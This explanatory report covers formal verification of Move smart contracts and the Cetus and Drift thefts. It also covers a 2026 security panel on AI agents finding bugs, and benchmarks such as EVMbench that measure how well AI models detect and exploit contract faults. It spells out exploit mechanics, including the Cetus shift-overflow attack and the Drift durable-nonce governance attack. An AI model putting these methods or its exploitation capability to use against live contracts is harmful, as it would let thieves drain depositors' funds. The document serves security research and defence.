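The `aborts_if` lines list the cases in which the transfer must fail and change nothing, and the `ensures` lines state what must be true after it succeeds. The opening condition rules out Alice paying herself. Without it, the specification would contradict itself, since the same balance would have to both fall and rise by *n*.

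The Prover then works through these steps:

1. It removes the references. The borrow checker has guaranteed that no other code can observe a value while a changeable reference to it exists, so the Prover can treat each change as taking the value out, altering it and putting it back.
2. It inserts the specification into the program as assumptions and claims. A property that must always hold, such as a minimum balance, becomes a claim after every instruction that could break it.
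3. It makes a separate copy of general-purpose code for each type of data that matters, which gives the solver simpler formulas.
4. It translates the result into Boogie, a language for verification tools, which turns it into logical formulas for a solver, by default Microsoft's Z3.

The solver looks for a counterexample. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the assumptions and *P*₀ is the claim, it searches for values that satisfy

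*P*₁ ∧ … ∧ *P*ₙ ∧ ¬*P*₀,

that is, every assumption together with the opposite of the claim. If no such values exist, the claim holds for every possible input. If the solver finds some, the Prover translates them back into a run of the Move program.

The search may never end, particularly when a specification covers all accounts at once. The 2020 version of the Prover often ran out of time, and the team had to switch off some of the properties it wanted to prove. The later version took a few minutes to verify all the Move code that ran the Diem blockchain. The largest module, 2,554 lines long, took 7.3 seconds. The team could therefore run the Prover on every proposed change and reject any that failed. The specifications took a lot of work to write. They ran to 6,500 lines for 8,800 lines of code, counting comments in both.

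Aptos, another blockchain that uses Move, has done the same for its own core code. *Securing Aptos Framework with Formal Verification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Prover checked 1,001 verification conditions in under two minutes. Each condition covers one procedure and everything claimed about it. One of the proofs, involving 96 procedures in 22 modules, concerns the code that runs at the start of every block of transactions. If that code aborted, the whole network would halt. While working on this proof, the team found and fixed arithmetic overflows, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it.

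The total for Aptos includes some weaker proofs. For complicated loops, the team checked only a limited number of iterations. It verified several mathematical functions, including square roots and powers, on 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255, although the real functions take 128-bit numbers. This check could miss a fault that appears only with very large numbers.

### Code that nobody has written yet

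A proof about a module covers the code that exists when the Prover runs. On a public blockchain, anyone can publish a new module the next day and call the old one from it. Patrignani and Blackshear (2021), in *Robust Safety for Move*, show how this can go wrong. Their example is a coin module with a record of the total supply, which must always equal the sum of all coins:

supply = Σ value(*c*).

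Every procedure in the module respects this rule, but one returns a mutable reference to a coin's `value` field. An attacker who owns a coin can call that procedure and use the reference to add 1,000 to the coin's value.

Patrignani and Blackshear call a module robustly safe if no outside code can break its rules. To check for this, they wrote what amounts to a small taint analysis, with the protected fields as the source and a procedure's return value as the sink. It gives each value one of three labels: not a reference, a harmless reference, or a reference that may lead to protected data. A procedure fails if it returns anything with the last label. Checking return values is enough because Move data cannot contain references, so a reference can escape only by being returned.

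Patrignani and Blackshear prove that a module is robustly safe if it passes the bytecode verifier, a sound prover and this analysis. The theorem covers all attackers, including those who write their code years later. They believe the Move Prover meets their definition of soundness but left the proof of that for later.

The analysis took 62 milliseconds on ten Move projects with 310 modules, while the Prover took 35 seconds. It flagged 3 of 2,717 procedures, all false positives. The counts include each project's dependencies, so popular libraries are probably counted several times, and some modules had no specification to violate. Three false alarms is still very few for an analysis designed to miss nothing. Thresher had to deal with hundreds. The main difference is that Move leaves out the language features that make such analyses imprecise.

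The three flagged procedures were designed to return references to internal data. One belonged to a container whose users need to change its contents. For that reason, Patrignani and Blackshear advised against making the check mandatory for all Move code.

### The Sui Prover

Klas (2025) writes in *Sui Prover* that Sui had no prover available when he built an exchange there in November 2022 and wanted to prove that nobody could drain it by trading. In 2024 "Sam", presumably Blackshear, introduced him to the founders of Asymptotic, a start-up that was building a prover for Sui. Asymptotic first used the Sui Prover in its own audits and later released it as open source.

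Klas was worried about rounding in a vault, a contract that takes deposits and issues shares in return. If the contract rounds a fraction the wrong way, a depositor gains a tiny amount each time and can repeat this until the vault is empty. Fuzzing is unlikely to find a case that comes up once in a trillion inputs. The Sui Prover proved that, for all inputs, issuing shares never lowers the share price. Klas also suspected that a procedure for closing bad loans might abort in a rare case. A day after he raised this, Asymptotic had proved that it would not. He still considers tests and audits necessary, particularly against attacks that exploit a contract's economics. Sui's announcement of the prover also says that the tool cannot replace audits.

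Klas published his account on 30 May 2025, eight days after the largest theft in Sui's history.

### The Cetus exploit

Cetus was the largest exchange on Sui. Its contracts hold pools of tokens that users deposited for others to trade against. A depositor asks for a share of a pool, measured in liquidity, and the contract calculates how many tokens they must deposit. On 22 May 2025, an attacker obtained enormous shares for almost nothing and cashed them in for other users' tokens. The loss was about $223 million, which BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) ranks as the year's largest theft from a financial service run by smart contracts.

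Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the theft to one line. Depositors on Cetus choose a price range, and the payment *a* for an amount of liquidity *L* is

*a* = *L* (*s*₁ − *s*₀) 2⁶⁴ / (*s*₀ *s*₁),

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the square roots of the lowest and highest price, stored as whole numbers. To multiply by 2⁶⁴, the program shifts the binary digits of *L* (*s*₁ − *s*₀) 64 places to the left. The result has to fit into 256 bits, so the number must be below 2¹⁹² before the shift. A procedure called `checked_shlw` was supposed to enforce this limit. Its author wrote the limit as `0xffffffffffffffff << 192`, which equals 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², about 2⁶⁴ times too high. Almost any number could pass.

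The attacker took out a flash loan and chose *L* at about 2¹¹³ and a price range for which *s*₁ − *s*₀ was about 2⁷⁹, so their product was just above 2¹⁹². The shift pushed the top bit past the 256-bit limit, leaving a small remainder. After division and rounding up, the contract required only one unit of the token. Calculated from Dedaub's figures, the correct amount was about 3 × 10²⁵ units. The attacker then withdrew the liquidity in several steps and repaid the loan. One such attack yielded about 5.7 million SUI.

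The attack broke none of the rules that Move's type system enforces. Nobody copied, forged or lost a coin, and the total supply stayed the same throughout. The contract sent genuine coins to the wrong person because it had miscalculated a price, which Move treats as an ordinary number. Move aborts when an addition or multiplication produces a number that is too large, but a left shift silently discards the excess digits. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* reported that Mysten's co-founder Adeniyi Abiodun insisted the bug was not in Move. He is right in the sense that the language worked as specified, and Dedaub notes that other languages with checked arithmetic treat shifts the same way, but the attack would have failed if the shift had aborted.

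Human reviewers missed the fault repeatedly. In early 2023 the audit firm OtterSec found a similar missing check in a version of the code for Aptos and recommended `checked_shlw` to fix it. The Cetus team introduced the wrong limit when it moved the code to Sui, and OtterSec and MoveBit both missed it when they audited the new version. According to Rekt's *Cetus*, a third firm, Zellic, finished its audit six weeks before the theft, but that audit did not cover integer-mate, the shared maths library that contained the procedure. Other projects on Sui had used the same library. Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* describes a scan that found three more had carried the fault, though all had fixed it by the time of the post.

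A one-line specification would probably have exposed it:

```
ensures !overflow ==> shifted == n * 2^64;
```

Here `overflow` and `shifted` stand for the two values that `checked_shlw` returns. Numbers in the Move Prover's specification language have no upper limit, so the multiplication on the right cannot overflow. For *n* = 2¹⁹², the faulty procedure returns 0 and reports no overflow, while the correct result under the specification is 2²⁵⁶. There is therefore a counterexample for the solver to find, and the procedure has no loops and only one decision. The same line would also have helped after the theft. According to Peera (2025), a forum for Sui developers, Cetus's first repair compared the number with 2¹⁹² but still let an edge case through, so a second repair was needed.

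This argument is untested, since nobody seems to have published a run of either prover on the procedure. The method was already known, however. OtterSec's *The Move Prover*, a guide from September 2022, used a library for 256-bit numbers as its worked example. Verification might still have failed if the programmer chose the wrong property to prove. A check on 8-bit numbers, like those at Aptos, could have missed a mistake in a 256-bit constant. A programmer who believed in the wrong limit might have copied it into the specification, and CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes a flawed specification that let deliberately broken code pass. Sui did not require Cetus to verify the library, and security practitioners were still arguing in April 2026 about whether verification should be compulsory.

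### Who may freeze stolen coins

The theft also tested a guarantee that blockchains provide independently of any programming language, that only a coin's owner can spend it. Within hours, Sui's validators, who run the computers that approve transactions, changed a configuration file so that their machines would refuse any transaction the attacker signed. This trapped about $162 million, but roughly $60 million had already left Sui.

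Mysten Labs proposed code that would have let a recovery transaction skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours, after protests. The Sui Foundation maintained that neither it nor Mysten Labs could block transactions or control validators. Critics questioned how independent the validators were. Blockworks pointed out that each validator had to put up 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, so validators might treat a strong hint from the foundation as an order. Marc Zeller, who leads governance at the lending service Aave, said Aave would never launch on Sui.

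The validators then voted on whether to take the frozen coins back. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to the SUI it held or others had entrusted to it, and Sui Foundation left out its own share. The foundation announced that validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake had voted yes. The resulting upgrade let one chosen address act as the attacker's two accounts, for one specified transaction each. The coins went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release them. Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec held two keys each.

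In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the vote with Ethereum's 2016 decision to reverse the DAO theft, which split that network in two. Less than 1 per cent voted against the recovery on Sui, and he reports no split there. Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital told him that the danger was the precedent, because the validators had frozen the coins before settling the rules, and the next request might be harder to justify. Cetus promised to repay its depositors in full, using its own reserves and a loan from the foundation to cover the funds the attacker kept.

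## What security practitioners reported in April 2026

On 3 April 2026, four months before he announced his move, Blackshear hosted a live discussion about AI with four people whose companies check smart contracts. The transcript, AlphaGrowth's *Sui Security Discussions* (2026), is probably the fullest public record of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic. His guests were Ben Samuels of the consultancy Trail of Bits, Seth Hallem of Certora, Robert Chen of OtterSec and Cosmin Radoi of Asymptotic. Certora and Asymptotic specialise in formal verification, and Asymptotic built the Sui Prover. OtterSec was one of the firms that did not catch the incorrect limit in Cetus's code.

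Blackshear began with coding agents, language models that read, write and run code over many steps with little supervision. He thought they had improved sharply around November 2025. An agent that can write code can also write a static analyser or an exploit, so both attackers and defenders gain. He expected crypto to be affected first, because smart contracts hold money, anyone can call them, and their bug bounties are large. Abhinav Garg, the product manager who wrote up the event for Sui, came away asking how quickly AI would change the balance between attackers and defenders. Blackshear gave that shift as a reason for his move in August.

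### Four tasks for an agent

Blackshear asked each guest for a moment when an agent had amazed them, and he offered his own. He had asked Claude to port Quandary, his taint analyser from Facebook, to Move. Quandary is written in OCaml and checks Java. He told Claude to treat a contract's entry points, the procedures that outsiders can call, as sources, and any use of money as a sink. Claude then ran the new tool on the whole corpus of Move programs and triaged the results, sorting real faults from false ones and urgent faults from minor ones. Blackshear said that the programming would once have taken a very long time and that people used to do all the triage by hand.

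Triage matters a great deal with these sources and sinks because a withdrawal procedure is supposed to let a stranger's request reach money. The analyser will therefore report plenty of good code, and somebody has to work out which requests lack a proper check. Blackshear didn't say how many reports the tool produced, how many were real, or how many real ones Claude threw out. His story is good evidence that porting an analyser now takes little work, but much weaker evidence that the triage was right. Move also suits such analyses, so the task was easier than it would have been in most languages.

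Samuels had tried to combine Slither, a static analyser for smart contracts, with a language model that could infer what the code was for, including who a contract's different users were. Early models called Slither at the wrong times or with malformed requests. In his experience, this problem went away only between Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 models.

His firm had since turned to errors involving units. A contract may store dollars, shares and prices all as plain whole numbers, so the compiler doesn't prevent code from adding dollars to shares. Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) describes a tool that has Claude label each number with its unit. One agent lists the units in the program, others write them into the code, and the labels then spread to every procedure that calls a labelled one or is called by one. A fault shows up as a mismatch between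 units, so finding it depends less on the model's opinion of whether the code looks dangerous.

In a test with ten runs per codebase, the tool found 93 per cent of the faults from the firm's unpublished audits, while a plain prompt found 50 per cent. Outsiders can't repeat the test without those audits, and the firm gave no figure for false alarms. The tool probably would not have helped Cetus, because the error there was in a limit rather than in the units.

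Radoi relayed a story from his co-founder, who was using an agent to extend the Sui Prover. The agent lacked information about who owned which data, so it added lines to the Sui compiler that printed what the compiler was doing, worked out its structure, and changed it to pass the missing information along. Radoi was impressed but called agents only intermittently brilliant. He said they made his team much faster, but he could not rely on them for audits or verification.

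Hallem asked Claude for a script to copy his contacts out of a sales database. The script worked, but it saved the files in a directory he couldn't access and handled his login key carelessly. When people get code this way, defenders have more to check.

### Seven faults each, three in common

Hallem also described a Certora researcher who had found seven critical faults in a client's complicated project. The client later brought him 200 reports from an AI tool. The client had laboriously rejected the first 160 but could not decide about the other 40, some of which puzzled the researcher too. He asked the model which were valid, went through its answer, and confirmed seven real faults, each of which would have let an attacker steal funds. He had already found three of them, and the other four were new to him.

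Together they had found 7 + 7 − 3 = 11 faults. Biologists have a method for estimating how many more there might be. They catch some animals in a lake or a wood, mark them, let them go, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the population is small. Software researchers have applied the idea to two people who inspect the same code, as El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain. If the inspectors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

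*N* = *n*₁ *n*₂ / *m*.

The model found three of the researcher's seven faults. If it catches three-sevenths of all faults, and it caught seven, then there should be

*N* = 7 × 7 / 3 ≈ 16.

By this estimate, about five serious faults were still in the code after both searches. Nobody on the panel did this calculation, and the numbers are too small for it to be reliable. With one more shared fault, the estimated total would have been about 12, and with one fewer, about 25. A correction for small samples, which El Emam and Laitenberger found the best choice for two inspectors, gives a total of 8 × 8 / 4 − 1 = 15.

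The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a fault the researcher found is no more likely than any other to appear in the model's list. That is doubtful, because some faults are easy for anyone to find, and these increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions and that this makes the estimates too low. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, the underestimation is largest with fewer than four inspectors.

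A person and a model may also be good at finding different kinds of faults, which would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. The same would happen if the client had fixed some of the faults the researcher found before running the AI tool, and Hallem did not mention whether both searches covered the same version of the code. He also told the story because it had astonished him, so he would not have mentioned a case in which the model found nothing new.

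Even so, an attacker could have used the four faults that a specialist had missed to rob the project. The client had trouble because only 7 of the 200 reports, or 3.5 per cent, were known to be real. An attacker with the same list would have had less trouble, since they could test each suspected fault on a private copy of the blockchain and stop at the first one that let them steal money.

### Duplicate reports in Sui's bug bounty

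Blackshear gave his own figures from Sui's bug bounty, which by then had paid out about $2.3 million over what he called three years. The number of reports had risen since language models arrived, and almost all the extra ones were what he called slop. Among the valid reports, only three had previously been duplicates of faults someone else had already reported, but then eight duplicates came in within one month.

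He attributed this to people giving a model the code and the bounty rules and getting back roughly the same answer. Samuels agreed, saying that many bounty hunters use a prompt or two that amount to "find the bugs", so they all find the faults that the model's training has prepared it to find. A skilled researcher can push the model into areas where the others don't look.

HackenProof's *Sui Protocol* (2023), the bounty's page, gives a start date of 16 September 2023, so the programme was about 30 months old. Three duplicates in that time is one every ten months, and eight in a month is about 80 times that rate. More bounty hunters could account for part of the increase. A duplicate requires two people to find the same fault, so the number of duplicates grows roughly with the square of the number of people searching, and nine times as many competent hunters would be enough to explain the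 increase without any AI. All eight might also concern a single fault that nine people reported. Blackshear did not say how many faults were involved.

Payments do not seem to have jumped in the same way. By October 2026 the bounty had paid $2,485,750 in total. It paid roughly $30,000 a month after the panel, compared with an average of about $75,000 a month before it. The total at the time of the panel is rounded, and payments can lag behind reports. Still, the lower payments fit Blackshear's account of many people finding the same faults better than they fit a surge in new and serious ones.

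Open-source maintainers outside crypto also received duplicate bug reports that spring. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, was receiving more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs, while the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complained that duplicates from people running the same AI tools had made the project's private security list almost unmanageable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

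Duplicate reports are a nuisance for maintainers, but they are also a warning. If two honest people independently find a fault in the same month, an attacker with the same model may well have found it too. Maintainers who keep a fault secret while they prepare a fix therefore have less time than before.

### Who should get a powerful tool first

Blackshear had sent his guests eight yes-or-no statements that he hoped would divide them. One was about whether publicly releasing a tool that reliably finds a certain share of the critical vulnerabilities in open-source code breaks coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling maintainers about a vulnerability before publishing it.

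Chen thought a tool that found a high enough share of faults should not be released without precautions, because one that found every fault would get everyone hacked on the day of release. He had just helped OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm publish EVMbench, a test of how well models find and exploit faults in smart contracts, along with the code to run it. The best model then scored about 40 per cent, which he considered low enough for release. His team had still run the tool on big projects first, and Paradigm had paid for developers to try it on their own contracts. At 85 or 90 per cent, he would want the major projects checked before any release.

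Samuels disagreed, basing his argument on what a tool costs to make. He imagined his firm writing instructions for Claude that found 80 per cent of critical faults. Warning every affected project would take three or four months, because many have no bug bounty and are hard to reach. Instructions are cheap to write, so an attacker might write the same ones in the meantime. If the firm published at once, honest researchers would run the instructions on everything they could, and he believed those researchers had far more money to spend on AI than the thieves. A new model, by contrast, costs billions to train, so its maker can wait three months without worrying that North Korea will build its own. Hallem would also hold back a tool that was very hard to reproduce.

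Samuels's argument is weaker on what happens after the search. If nobody can reach a project, an honest researcher can't report a fault in it, but a thief can still exploit it. Samuels gives the difficulty of contacting so many projects as his reason for not waiting, but it is also a reason to expect robberies if he published at once. His distinction between cheap instructions and expensive models holds up better. Within days, Anthropic had to make this choice with a real model, Claude Mythos. *Claude Mythos #2*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic gave the model first to selected organisations so that they could repair important software.

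### Open code, secret specifications

The guests split evenly on whether publishing a smart contract's source code had become safer than keeping it private. Hallem called the protection of closed source a mirage, because the compiled program sits on the blockchain and attackers can reconstruct the source from it. A team that believes its code is hidden may also skip checks it would run on public code. Blackshear agreed and called the models' ability to reverse-engineer programs superhuman.

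He added that before releasing a model, AI companies may try it on well-known open-source projects and privately report what they find. A prominent project that keeps its code closed misses that early warning. He thought the safest position was to write software that the AI companies themselves depend on, though he conceded that few smart contract developers could arrange this. A small open-source project gets no early warning, and thieves can use a model to read its code just as easily.

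Radoi had voted the other way but hardly defended closed source, since he also thought that models could now reverse-engineer everything. That argument is strongest for blockchains, where the compiled program is public anyway. It is weaker when a company runs its program only on its own servers, because attackers then have no compiled code to reverse-engineer.

Radoi wanted to keep specifications secret. A few months earlier, Asymptotic had planned to publish all of them so that anyone could repeat its proofs. It changed its mind after seeing how well agents reason about specifications. An attacker could use a published specification to learn which properties the firm has proved, and then look for those it has not.

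Blackshear pointed out that secrecy helps only while agents are worse at working out the correct specification from the code than at using one they are given. He thought that was still true, especially for short specifications, and for now he would also keep private any notes on old faults or on parts of the code that worried the team. He expected that people would eventually want all of it to be public.

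If users know only that a firm has verified a contract, they can't tell which property it proved, and Alice's faulty transfer could pass a proof of the wrong one. The firm might compromise by publishing the main guarantees and withholding the detailed working properties, but that would still show an attacker some of the gaps.

### Should verification be compulsory?

Three of the four guests agreed with another statement, that in 2026 nobody had a defensible reason to launch a new smart contract without formally verifying all its financial and access-control properties. Few projects do this verification, however.

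Chen was the exception. He argued that a proof is only as good as its specification and that teams forced to write one would often do it badly. He also said that some contracts don't need verification or don't suit it, and that fuzzing may work better for those with a lot of mathematics. He could imagine a narrower rule for vaults, or for contracts that require several people's signatures. The Cetus fault was arithmetical and a prover would probably have caught it, which counts against his point about mathematics. But the prover would have needed the right limit in the specification, which supports his main argument.

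Hallem would have agreed with the statement in 2025 as well. He argued that no amount of fuzzing shows that the next model will find nothing, whereas a proof rules out whole classes of fault whatever the attacker uses. He also said that smart contracts lack other defences, and compared launching one to putting Visa's payment system on the internet with its code on display and no firewall. He accepted that the mathematics is sometimes too hard for the tools and that nobody knows how to show that a specification is complete.

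Blackshear took a middle position. He saw no excuse for failing to specify who may do what in a contract, since every contract controls this and specifying it is not hard. He was less sure whether to verify that a contract's notifications match what users see on screen. Radoi, who went furthest, thought his firm might be only months away from proving that a contract on Sui could not fail catastrophically, though smaller losses would remain possible.

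### An audit or a plan for the next model

Blackshear also asked his guests to compare two teams. One has a first-rate audit before launch and nothing more. The other has no audit but has a plan for the 48 hours after each new AI model comes out, when everyone will be using it to examine everyone's code. All four guests preferred the audit, which Blackshear said made sense for auditors.

Blackshear doubted that one auditor with today's model could match all the honest researchers in the world with tomorrow's. Samuels replied that this misunderstands the purpose of an audit. If his firm finds three or four critical faults, there are probably many more, and a client who repairs only those few is still in danger. The audit should improve how the team tests its code, limits complexity and protects its secret keys, so that the code it writes next year is also sound. Blackshear agreed that a team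 needs both. Relying on outside researchers also has limits, since it helps only if the team can still change or pause the contract, and only if the fault is found before a thief exploits it.

Radoi, an auditor, worried about the same moment. His firm tries to stay one model generation ahead of what anyone can do with an ordinary coding agent. If it falls behind, each new model will expose faults in code the firm has already approved.

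Blackshear asked whether, within a year, simply asking a model to find all the critical faults would work as well as the elaborate systems that specialists build around models. Everyone answered no. Hallem expected attackers to invent new kinds of fault, and Samuels doubted that anyone could know what a model had failed to look at. Chen was closer to yes, because people don't find everything either and he expected AI to be very good at the common kinds of fault within a year or two.

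Blackshear was less sure that the answer was no. He cited a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, who asks the model about one file at a time. Blackshear reasoned that every fault is in some file, and that a capable enough model could start from a suspicious line and work backwards to everything else that matters.

This was probably the talk Carlini gave in San Francisco in early March, after a few weeks with Mythos. He showed faults that AI had found in Linux and in the publishing software Ghost, and said current models were better vulnerability researchers than he was, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. He also told the audience that the balance between attackers and defenders of the past two decades was probably ending. Samuels, by contrast, advised people to treat a model as a summarising machine that can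 point an expert to the riskiest code. He was describing the models his firm could use in April, and he expected the next one to be far better.

### The Drift theft

Chen came to the panel tired. He had stayed up all night helping after thieves robbed Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, two days earlier. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reported the first estimate of the loss. Drift later raised the estimate to about $295 million in its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026), more than thieves took from Cetus.

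Drift's code was complicated, but the thieves didn't need a fault in it. A small group, the Security Council, could change the exchange's settings if enough members signed. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

1. From 12 March the thieves prepared a worthless token. They created 750 million units, put a few thousand dollars into a market for it, and traded with themselves until its price history sat near one dollar.
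2. In late March they tricked council members into signing transactions that looked routine but contained hidden permissions. A Solana feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid for weeks.
3. On 27 March Drift moved to a new council in which two of five signatures were enough, with no waiting period before a change took effect.
4. On 1 April the thieves submitted the signed transactions. These made the token acceptable as security for loans and raised the withdrawal limits.
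5. They deposited the token at its invented price and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals, over about 12 minutes.

The security firm Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group, according to Drift (2026). Chen saw it as part of a trend in which thieves look for easier targets as code improves. AI that finds faults in code may therefore only move attacks to the people who hold the keys. That is plausible, but the Drift theft is weak evidence for it, because thieves were already targeting the people who sign transactions. The 2025 theft at the exchange Bybit, which Chen compared with Drift's and Garcia puts at nearly $1.5 billion, happened months before the improvement in coding agents that Blackshear described.

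The line between a fault in the code and a fault in the organisation is also not very clear. Chen pointed out that Drift had knowingly given the council its powers, which were safe as long as nobody deceived its members, and that one could call the council's existence a bug. The contract would have passed a proof that it obeyed the council, but it would have failed a specification requiring a two-day wait before every change to the settings, and the team would have had to think about why. Radoi argued for putting limits of this kind in the code, so that a contract survives even when attackers hold its owners' keys.

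### Witnesses with a stake in the answer

The people who favoured compulsory verification included the heads of two companies that sell it. Chen, who opposed it, runs a firm known for audits, which Drift later hired to restructure and audit its code. Samuels said that a person working with a model was vastly better than either alone, and that his firm had been unable to confirm contrary results from Anthropic. Blackshear joked that this was good for everyone's job security. He chose the questions and also had an interest, as an executive of the company behind Sui.

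None of this makes the testimony false, since specialists in verification may sell it because they believe in it. Some of what the guests said was also bad for their business, which makes it more credible. Radoi admitted that he could not rely on agents, although his firm was using them to make verification cheaper. Samuels warned that a client who had passed an audit and fixed the faults it found might still be in serious danger. Hallem told a story in which a client's AI tool found four ways to steal money that Hallem's own researcher had missed.

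Hallem's case shows that AI can find serious faults that an expert overlooked, but one case can't show how often this happens. The guests see only the projects that pay them and the faults that honest people report, and they learn what thieves can do mostly after a theft. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires code with known faults, so that its misses can be counted too. EVMbench uses such code.

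## Controlled tests of AI bug finding

EVMbench takes its faults from finished audits, so its scores count what an agent misses as well as what it finds. The first version, from February 2026, had 120 serious faults from 40 audits, most of them public competitions in which independent auditors race to find faults in a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three separate tasks, and Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the number of faults and the best early score for each:

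| Task | Scoring | Faults | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Another model checks which known faults appear in the agent's report | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Repair | The project's own tests must still pass and a known attack must fail | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploitation | A program checks how much money the agent took on a private blockchain | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

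The agents did best at exploitation, where they try to steal a contract's funds, but that task covers only a fifth of the faults and has a clearer goal than detection. An agent that is draining a contract can see whether the money has moved and keep trying. OpenAI found that agents doing detection sometimes stop after a single fault. GPT-5, which came out about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 33.3 per cent on exploitation.

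A repair can pass this kind of test and still be wrong. Researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects to fix, then ran the patches through tests that the maintainers had written for their own fixes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), the newest of three Claude generations stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 per cent of the time. One patch for PHP raised an error whenever the input looked unusual. This stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but broke calls that PHP should handle. EVMbench's repair task relies on existing tests and a known attack, so its 41.5 per cent figure may be too high.

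The answer key has mistakes too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, looked at the most recent audits in EVMbench and judged at least four of the serious faults listed in them invalid. One supposedly let a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails. Four faults out of 120 can separate two otherwise equal agents by 3.3 points, enough to reorder a ranking but not to change the overall results much. However, OpenZeppelin checked only part of the dataset. OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 faults and a top exploitation score of 71.0 per cent, without explaining the change.

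Companies that sell AI auditing tools have since scored above 60 per cent in detection. Dria's *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench* reports 64.2 per cent for its agent Kai, and Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (April 2026) reports 67 per cent for AuditAgent, or about 80 of the 120 faults. Both companies tested their own products, and EVMbench doesn't penalise false reports.

### Other tools and newer thefts

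Peng, Wu and Zhou, of Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, reran EVMbench's detection and exploitation tasks in early March 2026. EVMbench had mostly paired each model with its maker's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and scaffold, up from 14, and also ran three of the models on OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

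Claude Opus 4.6 again led in detection with 47.5 per cent, little changed from the top score in the original test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.0 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was used in the original test and is only three months older, scored 16.7. In exploitation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex, which led the original exploitation test, scored 49.7 at best. OpenCode beat the model makers' own scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points.

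Peng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold makes a material difference. That is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin, because they ran most combinations only once. If each fault were an independent draw, a score of 30 per cent on 120 faults would have a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 120) ≈ 4.2 points,

which is about as large as the biggest gaps between scaffolds. A fair coin would also favour OpenCode at least five times out of six in about one series in nine. The exploitation scores are noisier still. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5 per cent with low reasoning effort, 16.7 with medium and 29.2 with the highest, an order that is hard to explain except by chance. A ranking from single runs means little for models that are a few points apart.

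The models may also have seen reports on the audits in their training data, since about 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, each with one known fault, and tested eight combinations on them. Seven of the eight scored higher than on EVMbench, whereas one would expect lower scores if memory had inflated the EVMbench results. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 faults on which it was graded, or 65 per cent, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 20.8 to 42.9 per cent. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools fell, from 37.5 to 30.0 per cent.

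This doesn't rule out memorisation on EVMbench, because the new faults may have been easier to find. A thief had already found each of them, and all or nearly all the agents found six. No agent found another four, most of which involved several contracts or assumptions specific to one project.

The results for exploitation were very different. Five agents each got a copy of the blockchain from just before each theft and six hours to make a profit. All 110 attempts failed. In many, the agent spent most of the time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions. OpenAI and its partners had concluded that finding faults was the main obstacle, partly because hints greatly improved GPT-5.2's exploitation score. It rose from 62.5 to 76.4 per cent when the model was told how the fault worked, and to 95.8 per cent when it also got hints about the grading. Peng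 and colleagues consider their agents' failure to exploit any of the faults a direct contradiction of that conclusion.

The zero probably also owes something to the set-up. In a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested three older models on contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Those models developed exploits worth $4.6 million in total. The models that scored zero also date from February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model of that name scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a different test.

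### Eight audits done again by agents

Dedaub, the firm that traced the Cetus theft to a single line of code, tested AI agents on its own past work. It gave them the code from eight finished audits but withheld the reports, which served as the answer key. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* reported the results in November 2026. Dedaub's auditors had found 61 serious faults, 8 rated critical, 14 high and 39 medium. The agents ranged from a leading model with one short prompt to pipelines that map a project, search it in parallel and try to prove each fault before reporting it.

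On the six audits of Solidity code, the median agent found 45 per cent of the serious faults, up from 23 per cent when Dedaub ran the same test in June. A single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now beat June's full pipelines. The best pipeline still did better, at 60 per cent, but Dedaub had rerun it on only four of the six audits. It cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for the single prompt.

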